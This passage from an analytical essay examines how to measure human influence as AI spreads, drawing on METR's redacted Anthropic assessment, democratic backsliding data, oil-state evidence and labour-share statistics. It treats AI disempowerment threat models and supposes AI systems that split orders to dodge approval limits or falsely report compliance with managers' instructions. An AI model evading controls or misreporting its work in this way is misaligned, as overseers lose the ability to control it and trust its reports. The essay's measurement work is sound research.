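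Confidential interviews would help separate reviewers who missed an error from those who saw it and kept quiet. If a reviewer says she noticed eight of ten planted errors but formally rejected only four, more training in spotting errors would not solve the main problem. The council could also check what happened to people who objected often. If they were more likely than their colleagues to miss a promotion or have their contracts end early, others will have learned not to object. This comparison needs care in a small office, where frequent objectors may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

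### What outside evaluators can see

Reviewers inside a company depend on it for their pay, which may make them less willing to object. Outside evaluators can avoid this, but they usually depend on the company for access. METR, a non-profit evaluator, depended on Anthropic for access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the data covered unreleased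 models, but that METR neither requested nor received access to them. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same report. Brinsa writes that the central estimate in that version was just below two and that Anthropic thought the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then, which readers of the public report could not have checked.

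METR could see more than it could publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than if the report seemed complete. But they still have to trust METR's judgement on a question where the evidence allowed several interpretations. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR would not have been surprised if the true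 figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic redacted the details because information about what speeds up AI research could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason not to publish them, but it doesn't count against showing the evidence to a second evaluator in confidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, but declined to give the committee the full report. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy.

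Outside oversight can fail at the same steps as a reviewer's check of a permit. Useful measures include the share of an evaluator's requests that the company grants, how quickly it answers them, whether the evaluator can test systems directly, and how much of the important evidence a second team can examine. A regulator could give two teams the same private data and see whether they independently reach the same conclusion. The regulator should also record what the company changed as a result, because METR can publish a disagreement but cannot make Anthropic act on it.

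An evaluator may also never learn that some relevant evidence exists. To check this, the evaluator could ask a random sample of the company's researchers, in confidence, which records they would consult to answer the same question, then count how many of those records it had received.

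## What weakening political institutions show

Records of how people supervise AI cover only a few years, but political records cover centuries. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) scores how far governments answer to their citizens, in some countries as far back as 1789. Since the mid-2000s, Gallup has asked people in most countries to rate their lives. Comparing V-Dem's scores with Gallup's ratings is the best available test of whether people can lose control of a large institution while reporting that they are doing well. The test is imperfect because the people who gained power when citizens lost control were politicians, who still needed officials, soldiers and at least some voters.

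### How institutions weaken while their forms survive

In institutional decay, an institution keeps its outward form while losing its ability to do its job or answer to the public. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington made this a central idea of *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). He judged an institution's strength by whether it could adapt to new tasks and leaders, had many specialised parts, was independent of any one family, class or army, and had members who agreed on how to settle disputes. He argued that growing wealth and education could weaken institutions because people made political demands faster than parties and ministries could learn to handle them. He expected this to lead to instability, violence and corruption, which are noticeable without a special indicator.

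The automated town has the reverse problem, since people are dropping out of its institutions, but Huntington's criteria still apply. The council does badly on adaptability, for instance, because nobody is left who could give the system a new task.

In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), Francis Fukuyama described two ways strong institutions weaken. People stay attached to old rules after circumstances have changed, or well-placed insiders capture the institution for their families and allies. One of his examples is the United States Forest Service, which began as a model of expert administration and gradually lost its independence as Congress and the courts gave it conflicting tasks. Such decay usually makes government worse at its job, so wellbeing surveys might detect it.

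Democratic backsliding, in which those in power weaken the institutions that sustain a democracy, can happen without affecting services. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) argues that open coups and election-day fraud have become less common, while "executive aggrandizement" has become more common. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader uses a majority in parliament, a referendum or a friendly court to remove the checks on his power one at a time, and each step is legal or appears legal.

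Hungary is the standard example of weakening political institutions. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without the opposition. The new government set up a media regulator run by its own appointees. It cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out about a tenth of them, and redrew the electoral districts. In 2014 the two parties' share of the vote fell to 45%, but they still won two thirds of the seats.

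Kimberly Lane Scheppele, a legal scholar, called the result a "Frankenstate". Many of its rules existed in some respectable democracy, so someone who examined them separately would find little wrong, because the harm came from their combination. An inspector who only checked that the automated town still had a council, elections and a complaints office would make the same mistake.

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman explain in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) how a ruler can stay popular throughout such a process. Most people cannot observe directly whether a ruler is competent, so they judge by their living standards and by the news. The ruler buys off or silences the few who are better informed, and spends on propaganda for everyone else. While the economy does well, he needs little bribery, censorship or propaganda. Citizens may then sincerely approve of him, based on what they have been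 allowed to find out.

The theory suggests checking for a gap between the views of well-informed people and everyone else's, which Guriev and Treisman found in autocracies of this type. But the theory concerns opinions of the ruler. It applies less well to life evaluation, because state television can more easily persuade viewers that the finance minister is competent than that they can afford their rent.

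### How V-Dem scores a country

Some facts about a political system are on record, such as who won an election, but others require judgement, such as whether a parliament would investigate the government if it broke the law. V-Dem asks experts to make these judgements. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 4,200 people have contributed. About 61% of them were born in or live in the main country they rate, and 77% have a doctorate.

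Usually at least five experts answer each question about a country for each year, typically by choosing a level from 0 to 4. A statistical model then combines their answers, adjusting for some experts being stricter than others and giving less weight to those whose answers are erratic. To measure strictness, V-Dem has experts rate descriptions of fictitious countries, as wellbeing researchers do with fictitious lives, and some experts also rate several real countries.

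The model's results feed into indices that run from 0 to 1. The broadest one used here, the Liberal Democracy Index, combines two others:

index = 0.25*E*^1.585 + 0.25*L* + 0.5*E*^1.585*L*

*E* is the Electoral Democracy Index, which covers freedom of expression and association and the conduct of elections. *L* covers the courts, the legislature's power over the government, civil liberties and the rule of law. The last term is larger for countries that score well on both. In 2025 Hungary scored 0.42 on *E* and 0.67 on *L*, which gives 0.06 + 0.17 + 0.08, or about 0.32. With the same *L* and a perfect *E*, it would have scored 0.75. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the index that covers the media and elections, which the total alone does not show.

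V-Dem also publishes margins of error. Hungary's score of 0.32 has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so small year-to-year changes mean little. The project recalculates its whole series every year, so it is unsafe to compare scores from different years' reports.

### Life evaluations beside democracy scores

The latest life evaluations come from Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, and the older ones from earlier editions. As Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* (2026) explains, the figure published for each year is really an average over three years. These periods do not overlap:

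| Average life evaluation (0–10) | 2010–12 | 2013–15 | 2016–18 | 2019–21 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Serbia | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Latvia | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Türkiye | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| India | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Venezuela | 7.0 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

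V-Dem's scores for the same countries in 2025 were:

| Country | Liberal Democracy Index | Elections, media and association (*E*) | Courts, legislature and civil liberties (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Serbia | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Latvia | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Türkiye | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| India | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Venezuela | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

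Serbia is the clearest case of political institutions weakening while reported wellbeing rises. Its Liberal Democracy Index fell from about 0.52 in 2009 to 0.21. This was the second-largest drop Nord and colleagues found among countries whose ongoing decline did not follow recent democratisation. Over much the same period, life evaluations rose more in Serbia than in any other country Helliwell and colleagues could compare.

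Hungary had the largest drop of all, from about 0.77 in 2009. Roughly half of it came within little more than four years of Orbán's taking office, while life evaluations were rising. They peaked around 2020 and have since slipped slightly. The slip looked worse in the rankings, where Hungary went from 56th to 69th in a single year, as Daily News Hungary's *A new survey reveals that Hungarians are much less happy than they* were the year before reported. But many countries have similar scores in the middle of the list, and Hungary's average had fallen by only about 0.1. (V-Dem's scores for 2025 predate the Hungarian election of April 2026.)

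The most useful comparison is with Latvia, whose average life evaluation in 2019–21 was almost identical to Serbia's. Both had risen by over a point in less than a decade. No one could have guessed from those two series alone that Latvia was a liberal democracy and that Serbia had become what V-Dem calls an electoral autocracy, where several parties compete in elections that are not free and fair.

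Other countries do not fit the pattern. Türkiye's index took about a decade to fall by 0.22 and now stands at 0.11. Its life evaluation held steady at first, then dropped sharply amid high inflation and a falling currency. It has since recovered, and *Türkiye ranks 94th in UN-backed global happiness index* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports a rise from 5.2 to 5.3 in the latest edition. In India the index fell from about 0.57 in 2008 to 0.26, and people rated their lives lower for most of that time, even though incomes grew quickly. Venezuelans lost their democracy and their livelihoods, and their ratings fell by more than two points before partly recovering.

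These countries were not a random sample, so they cannot show how often political control and life evaluations diverge. They do show that life evaluations can rise, stay flat or fall as political control declines. Serbia and Hungary show that life evaluations can rise during such a decline for a decade or more.

### Income and other explanations

Economic growth is the obvious reason why people might feel better while their institutions weaken. In Helliwell and colleagues' regressions on 155 countries, doubling income per head is associated with a life evaluation about 0.2 points higher (0.297 × ln 2), holding health, social support and several other factors constant. At that rate, income alone would explain only a small part of Serbia's gain of almost two points. But this probably understates the effect of growth, which also improves health and creates jobs. Hungary's unemployment rate,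 for example, fell from around 11% in 2010–12 to well under half that by the end of the decade.

Much of Central and Eastern Europe was still suffering from the financial crisis in 2010–12, so part of the later rise was a recovery that would have happened under almost any government. Helliwell and colleagues describe a long convergence in happiness between Eastern and Western Europe. The five countries with the biggest gains since 2006–10 are Serbia, Bulgaria, Georgia, Latvia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Democracy has broken down in Serbia and Georgia, according to V-Dem, while Latvia's is healthy.

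Most plausibly, something regional raised life evaluations, and the loss of political control did little to stop the rise. There is no sign that the loss itself made anyone happier. Hungarians might have gained more if their courts and newspapers had not been weakened, but Latvia's rise was only slightly larger than Hungary's, so any such effect is hard to detect in these figures.

Emigration could also have contributed. Hundreds of thousands of people have left Hungary and Serbia for richer parts of Europe. If discontented people were more likely to leave, their departure would have raised average reported wellbeing among those who stayed and removed some of the people most likely to complain. Albert Hirschman described the same effect among the customers of Nigeria's railways.

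People may also be misreporting, which the earlier experiments on Vladimir Putin's popularity tried to measure. Misreporting is a weak explanation for Serbia and Hungary, where people criticise the government openly, and a stronger one for the Gulf.

### The dispute over expert ratings

A comparison like this depends on the accuracy of the democracy scores, which some political scientists doubt. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked instead at objective indicators, such as how well incumbents do in elections. If leaders everywhere were making elections less fair, incumbents should have been winning more often. The paper found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade.

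*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) considers two explanations for the mismatch. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps from reading so many articles about democracy in crisis, and marked countries down for things they would once have overlooked. Or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that the objective data do not capture. Little and Meng concede that they cannot rule out a decline that only human judgement can detect, but argue that the existing evidence does not justify claiming one.

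Defenders of the ratings replied that the objective indicators are too narrow, because they mostly cover elections while much of the reported damage is to the press, the courts and civil society. A count of murdered journalists, another objective measure, can also mislead, because a government has no need to kill reporters once it has frightened them into silence or arranged for its friends to buy the newspapers.

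*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) tries to combine the two approaches. It uses easily observed facts to predict the scores of three well-known indices, then compares the predictions with the actual scores. It finds a decline that started later and was milder than in some of the original indices. The average level of democracy fell modestly at most. The ratings of Freedom House, an American pro-democracy organisation, matched the observable facts least well.

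V-Dem's leaders are divided over how to describe the trend. Nord and colleagues write that democracy for the average person in the world is back to its 1978 level. That figure weights countries by population, so India and the United States affect it heavily. If every country counts equally, the average has fallen by about 10% since 2012. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of its conclusions overstated. They point out that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their Liberal Democracy Index between 2024 and 2025. One of the four is John Gerring, who also worked on the study with Weitzel.

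The dispute matters less for Hungary and Serbia than for the world average. Little and Meng (2024) note in their closing response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that everyone involved agrees at least some countries are backsliding. A drop of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 is also far too large to attribute to a change of mood among experts.

Election results are objective, but they can't show whether satisfied voters could remove the incumbents, who would win either way. Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness. Experts can consider what would happen if voters changed their minds, but they may also rate a country too generously because it is doing well. That bias would hide the gap between wellbeing and control that an investigator is looking for.

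Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to the different measures, recommends expert ratings and objective data for tracking trends across countries and over time, and records of individual events, such as a raid on a newsroom, for studying how erosion and resistance happen. An investigator could use these records to check whether a sudden fall in an expert score matches actual events. V-Dem could test its experts by having them rate the same fictitious countries every few years. If those ratings drifted downwards, part of the apparent decline in real countries would be due to a change in the experts' standards.

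### Which parts weaken first

Elections usually decline later than other parts of democracy. Nord and colleagues write that freedom of expression often falls first, and they list checks on the executive among the other early targets. Of the 44 countries they class as becoming more autocratic in 2025, 32 had increased censorship of the media and 30 had increased repression of civil society groups. These counts show which methods are common, but not necessarily which come first. The principal investigators' graphs of world averages provide better evidence of the order. Freedom of expression and freedom of association declined first, while the quality of elections stayed roughly flat in countries that still held them.

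The United States shows the pattern at high speed. The principal investigators attribute its decline in 2025 mostly to reduced media freedom and to Congress's failure to hold the executive to account. Of the V-Dem scores below, which run from 0 to 1, the one for legislative constraints fell the most:

| V-Dem measure for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
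| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Electoral Democracy Index | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Congress kept all its legal powers during that year, but the experts judged it less likely to use them. On a scale from 0 to 4, their rating of whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. The average American life evaluation was 6.8 in 2023–25, a little higher than in the previous edition, but two of the three years in that average came before the sharpest part of the fall.

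Part of this ordering is an artefact of V-Dem's method. Experts reassess most questions about the conduct of elections only in years when a country holds one, so the American scores for 2025 still describe the 2024 vote. If a government undermined the electoral commission the week after an election, V-Dem's main election scores might not show it for years. Falling election scores are therefore a late warning, both because leaders tend to attack elections later and because the scores are updated infrequently.

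In the automated town, the closest equivalents of these early signs would be people outside the council becoming less able to find out what the system did, and councillors asking about it less often. Both could happen well before residents noticed any change in elections or bus services.

### Whether voters can undo it

An election that removes a government is the closest political equivalent to a reversal test. Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of the declines in the current wave, which they date from around 2000, have been reversed, most of them around the end of the first electoral cycle. Of the declines now under way, 28 began in democracies, and 15 of those democracies have already broken down. These figures are compatible because the second excludes countries that have already recovered, which makes breakdown look more likely than it is.

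Changing the government is also quicker than restoring the checks on its power. Polish voters removed the Law and Justice party from power in 2023, and V-Dem counts Poland among the recovering democracies, with a score of 0.64 in 2025. But the president, an ally of the former government, could veto the new government's plans for the courts. Investigators should time the two kinds of reversal separately, as in Robodebt, where people got individual debts cancelled for years before the rule behind them changed.

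The many recoveries are a reason for some optimism, but if most successful reversals come early, a wellbeing indicator that changes only after ten years is of little use to voters. The recoveries also depended on safeguards that AI could weaken, including election officials who counted votes honestly and soldiers who would not fire on crowds.

### Oil and accountability

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, such as oil income, instead of taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use such states to illustrate how a government can become more independent of its people. Citizens who pay little tax participate less in politics, and the ruler can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

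Gulf states are evidence that high wellbeing and low political control can coexist. In 2023–25 people in Saudi Arabia rated their lives at 6.817 and people in the United States at 6.816, although Saudi Arabia's Liberal Democracy Index was only 0.05. The average for the United Arab Emirates is harder to interpret because Helliwell and colleagues count residents regardless of citizenship, and most people who live there are foreigners. Many came for the wages and can go home if conditions worsen, but they cannot vote. The Emirates also did not lose a democracy during these years, so the country provides no evidence about what happens during a loss of control.

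Michael Ross tested the wider theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries more reliant on oil exports were more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. He also found some support for three mechanisms: low taxes and generous spending reduce the pressure for accountability, oil pays for stronger security forces, and oil-based growth does not bring the changes in education and work that tend to precede democracy.

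Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that countries that depend on oil differ from others in many ways, some of which may have made them authoritarian before anybody drilled a well. They therefore compared countries with their own past, using data going back as far as 1800. Becoming more dependent on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian, and in many of their tests it seemed to help democracy slightly.

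Jørgen Andersen and Ross went back to the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a marked harmful effect from about 1980. They attribute this to governments nationalising the industry in the 1970s, before which foreign companies had taken much of the profit. In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), Kevin Tsui instead followed countries after they discovered oil. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about what Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades.

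Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, since oil money is unlikely to free a government from depending on its citizens before the government receives it. But splitting the data at a date chosen with hindsight makes a result somewhat less secure. The evidence is also mainly about autocracies that fail to become democratic, and is weaker on whether oil destroys a working democracy. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still has one of the highest scores in the world, at 0.85. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades before its decline began.

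Kuwait lies between the two. It had an elected parliament with real powers for decades, despite its oil. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution, and the Liberal Democracy Index fell from about 0.30 in 2023 to 0.13 in 2025. Life evaluations also fell, from 6.95 in 2021–23 to 6.54 in 2023–25, though they had been even lower a few years before. Kuwait is therefore not a clear case of wellbeing rising while control falls.

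### How far AI revenue resembles oil

The oil evidence moderately supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument that a government that depends on AI revenue would have less reason to please its citizens. It suggests that a government's source of revenue affects how accountable it is to its people, at least when the government controls that revenue.

That condition may not hold for AI. Governments own most of the world's oil, but private companies own the leading AI systems. These companies can also threaten to build their next data centre in another country, whereas an oil field can't be moved. A government that depended on a few such companies might answer to them more than a ruler with a nationalised oil company answers to anyone. Most countries have no leading AI company to tax, so their workers could lose bargaining power without the government gaining any revenue to share out. The Gulf is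 a poor guide to what would happen in those countries.

The starting point also differs, because the countries with the most advanced AI companies include long-established democracies, and Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive large, easy revenues. But Norway had to resist only the money, since its government still needed Norwegians to teach, police, and run the ministries. Gulf rulers also need obedient officers and clerks who turn up to work, and they employ a large share of their citizens partly to keep them content. If AI could also do those jobs, governments would depend on people even less than oil states do now, and the comparison with oil would understate the danger.

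When oil prices fall, rulers have to raise money from their citizens. Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax in 2018, after several years of cheap oil, and tripled it in 2020. Saudis did not get an elected parliament in return, so making rulers depend on taxes again does not by itself restore citizens' control, at least within a few years.

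## Measuring human influence over economies, culture and government

Democracy scores cover governments, but people also influence the world through what they earn, buy and create. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they suggest tracking the shares of GDP that go to human labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that people made. For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation and whether democratic mechanisms still change outcomes. Statisticians have tracked labour's share for decades, but several of the other indicators need a workable definition before they can be measured.

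### Labour's share and AI's share

Labour's share of income measures how much the economy still pays for human work, and so roughly how much workers could disrupt the economy by withholding that work. The best-known American series divides pay and benefits in nonfarm businesses by the value of those businesses' output, as FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) explains. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts its peak at 66.2%, in late 1960. It fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In the third quarter it was 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point, lower than a year earlier.

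A measure for the whole economy is lower still. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) measures workers' income against GDP instead of gross domestic income. The two totals should be equal in principle, but statisticians build them from different data. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as having stayed near 60% for over a century. Comparing that with the 49.6% would show a drop of ten points, but part of it could come from mixing definitions.

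It is unclear how much of the decline AI has caused. Labour's share of income began to fall in 2001, long before current AI, according to a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve reported in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to manufacturing moving overseas. On the recent drop, Scheid (2026) attributes part of the rise in productivity to AI, but an economist cited in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) says that the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI. AI cannot explain most of a decline that began 25 years ago, though it could be speeding it up. Economists could test this by checking whether labour's share fell faster in industries that adopted AI early, and only after they adopted it.

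Even if AI did cause a fall in labour's share of income, that would be weak evidence about control. Labour's share counts a chief executive's salary as well as a cleaner's. It can also hold steady while people lose control, as it would in a hospital where nurses kept their jobs and salaries but had to follow an AI system's instructions about every patient.

AI's own share of GDP is harder to calculate. The standard national accounts divide income among employees, owners and governments, so payments for AI are spread across software, cloud services and company profits. Even an accurate figure could understate how much the economy depends on AI, because it would reflect price as well as use. Americans spend only around 2% of GDP on electricity, but very little of the economy would work without it. If competition made AI very cheap, its share of GDP could fall even as it took over most office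 work.

### Decisions and purchases

The fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes would be a more direct measure of control, if researchers could agree on what counts as making a decision. Suppose a company's directors vote on every acquisition, but an AI system first reduces 5,000 possible targets to a shortlist of three. Formally, people make all of the decisions. To find out how much the shortlist determines the outcome, the company could have a separate team pick its own three from the same 5,000 for a random sample of acquisitions. It could then show the directors all six without saying who chose which, and count how often they prefer a target that the system left out.

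Usage records are a poor measure of human influence because they track tasks rather than who makes the major decisions. In its September 2025 report on how people and businesses use Claude, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses through its programming interface followed automation patterns, in which Claude does the task with little back-and-forth, compared with about 50% in its consumer app. Many of these tasks were coding and office administration. A business could automate 77% of its tasks while people still made every major decision, or it could automate only 5% but include setting its prices.

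Companies could measure unsupervised spending by adding a field to their existing payment records for whether a person approved each purchase before the money left the account. The total for unapproved purchases would show how much AI systems can commit without anyone's agreement, but it would not directly measure lost control. Software has bid for advertising space and reordered stock without human approval for many years, and a firm that spends $10 million this way on printer paper has given up less control than one whose system signs a single unbreakable $1 million lease. An approval limit can also distort the figure, because a system with a $500 limit could split a $2,000 order into five parts and never need permission. A purchase that a manager approves without reading would still count as supervised, so the company would have to plant errors in some requests to check whether managers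 catch them. The most useful version would report unrecoverable spending separately.

### Songs, laws and votes

If people stop making most of what others read, watch and hear, they lose one of their main ways of influencing each other's values. This indicator is limited to widely consumed work because the amount of AI content produced can differ greatly from the amount people consume. The music service Deezer reported in November 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks made up about a third of its daily uploads but only around 0.5% of streams, and it judged most of those streams fraudulent. Uploads alone would suggest that AI was rapidly displacing people in music, even though the streaming figures showed little sign of it. These figures are a year old, and music may be unusual because listeners often care who the singer is.

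Human influence over culture can also fall without changing the share of works made by humans. If a recommendation system determines which human songs anyone hears, musicians may write whatever it promotes, while the share of human-made music stays at 100%. AI can increase people's cultural influence too, for example by letting speakers of a small language make a television series they couldn't otherwise have afforded.

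Kulveit and colleagues are interested in the complexity of legislation because they worry that people cannot control laws they do not understand. The texts are public, so researchers can count words, cross-references and exceptions. Using such counts, Katz, Coupette and colleagues found in *Complex societies and the growth of the law* (2020) that federal legislation in the United States and Germany had grown considerably between 1994 and 2018. Human drafters evidently produced this growth without AI. A short law can also leave people with less control than a long one, since a single sentence could hand every benefit claim to an automated system. It would be better to test understanding directly by giving legislators a bill they are about to vote on, describing ten families, and asking which of them would gain. Running the test with and without an AI assistant would show how much the legislators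 depended on its explanation.

The most direct indicator of human control is whether democratic mechanisms still change outcomes. V-Dem's experts judge parts of this every year, and political scientists have tried to measure it from policy records. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls on 1,779 proposed policy changes, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, with what the government then did. After accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups, they found that the average citizen's views had almost no independent effect. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans had agreed on about 90% of the proposals, so average citizens often got what they wanted. Both sides may be right. The disagreement is over Pettit's condition that people get an outcome *because* they prefer it. If AI systems become good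 at predicting what voters want, policy could match public opinion more closely even as votes have less effect on it.

### What the existing trackers count

The website *Tracking AI Influence* was set up in response to the idea of gradual disempowerment, and gathers "important metrics that indicate the influence of AIs over important societal functions", along with related news. A public dashboard makes trends easier to notice, but measuring AI's influence doesn't necessarily show how much influence people have. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that most arguments about AI takeover try to show that AI systems could gain vast power, but neglect to show that humans would lose theirs. Power is not always a fixed quantity. For example, when a town gets a fire engine, it has a powerful new machine and its residents can do more than before.

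Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, is much more detailed. In January, Anthropic (2026) introduced measures of five things: the skills of the user and the AI, how complex the task is, how much autonomy Claude has, whether it succeeds, and whether the purpose is personal, educational or work. The trend has been mixed. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that collaborative use, in which Claude complements the user's abilities, had increased slightly since November in the consumer app and through the programming interface.

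Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. A typical blog post took a single human prompt in Claude Code, compared with 13 rounds of discussion in the other products.

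Someone who uses a single prompt to produce a post may no longer care what it says, or may have known exactly what she wanted and described it well. Longer conversations are just as ambiguous. In the best-paid third of occupations, users took about 1.5 times as many turns per conversation as in the worst-paid third, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that people remain involved in the most valuable work. The extra turns could come from users steering Claude or struggling to get it to do what they asked.

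The same report links usage to a survey of about 9,700 people. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work, and felt that their skills were growing in value. This could be because delegation gave them more power, or because they resemble the users in Oberman's model, whose approval rises as their control falls. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its respondents are also unusual, as about 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees.

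The Index's largest omission is what happens after the conversation. It records that Claude drafted a contract, but not whether anyone could have negotiated different terms. It also covers only one company's products. There still seems to be little work in the field. *Metrics to Track Human Influence*, an unsigned online map of work on the subject, lists only two resources, the Index and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

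### Heavy use without loss of control

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises the main objection to proposals for measuring human influence, which is that many of them don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense. A shop owner who cannot program might describe the booking system she wants, get it the same afternoon, and have it changed whenever she likes. She would score at the maximum on a measure of AI adoption, but she has gained control over something she previously had to accept as her supplier provided it.

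This objection is right, and other work supports it. Sharma and colleagues treat situational disempowerment as different from deference, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that dependence does not necessarily produce disempowerment. Adoption figures are still useful because they show where people have handed over work, and so where it is worth checking whether those people can still get what they want.

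The forum post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews of people who use AI in a particular job, and also asking whether people can predict important features of what the system will do. In its example, an artist has power if she can produce the particular picture she has in mind. Prompting an image generator is often closer to curation, because she picks the best of its outputs. A commenter contrasts this with the piano, which lets composers make music they could not make with their voices alone. To distinguish producing an intended picture from curation, an investigator could have artists describe the picture they want before they start, then ask strangers to match the finished pictures to the descriptions.

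### Testing influence in a company

The same idea can repair an adoption figure for an organisation. The investigator changes what people ask for and checks whether the outcome changes with it. Let X and Y be two outcomes that people might want. Then

influence = P(X happens, if people ask for X) − P(X happens, if people ask for Y)

The result is 1 if the outcome always follows the request and 0 if requests make no difference. Subtracting the second term removes credit for what the system would have done anyway.

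Suppose a furniture retailer lets an AI system place 90% of its orders. Its managers sometimes want a shop to favour local suppliers and sometimes want the cheapest. They choose 100 shops where either policy would be acceptable, and pick 50 at random in which to ask for local suppliers. In the rest they ask for the cheapest. Three months later they count the shops that bought mainly from local suppliers. They had run the same test a year earlier, when human buyers placed every order. The table shows two possible results for the AI system:

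| Who places the orders | Share of orders AI places | Mainly local, when asked for local | Mainly local, when asked for cheapest | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human buyers, last year | 0% | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.40 |
| AI system, first possible result | 90% | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.80 |
| AI system, second possible result | 90% | 30 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 0.04 |

In the first case, the managers have gained influence by automating, because the human buyers often stuck to their usual suppliers whatever head office wanted. In the second, they have lost nearly all of it, even if the system acknowledges every instruction and writes a convincing report on how it complied. Adoption is 90% in both cases. With 50 shops in each group, the margin of error on the last result is about 0.19 either way, so the managers may still have a little influence, but certainly less than in the first case.

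These results concern only the managers. In both cases, the buyers who used to choose the suppliers have lost their influence, and testing what happens when those buyers ask for something would show this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a single score for effective human agency, from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that this score does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A company should therefore report a separate figure for each group.

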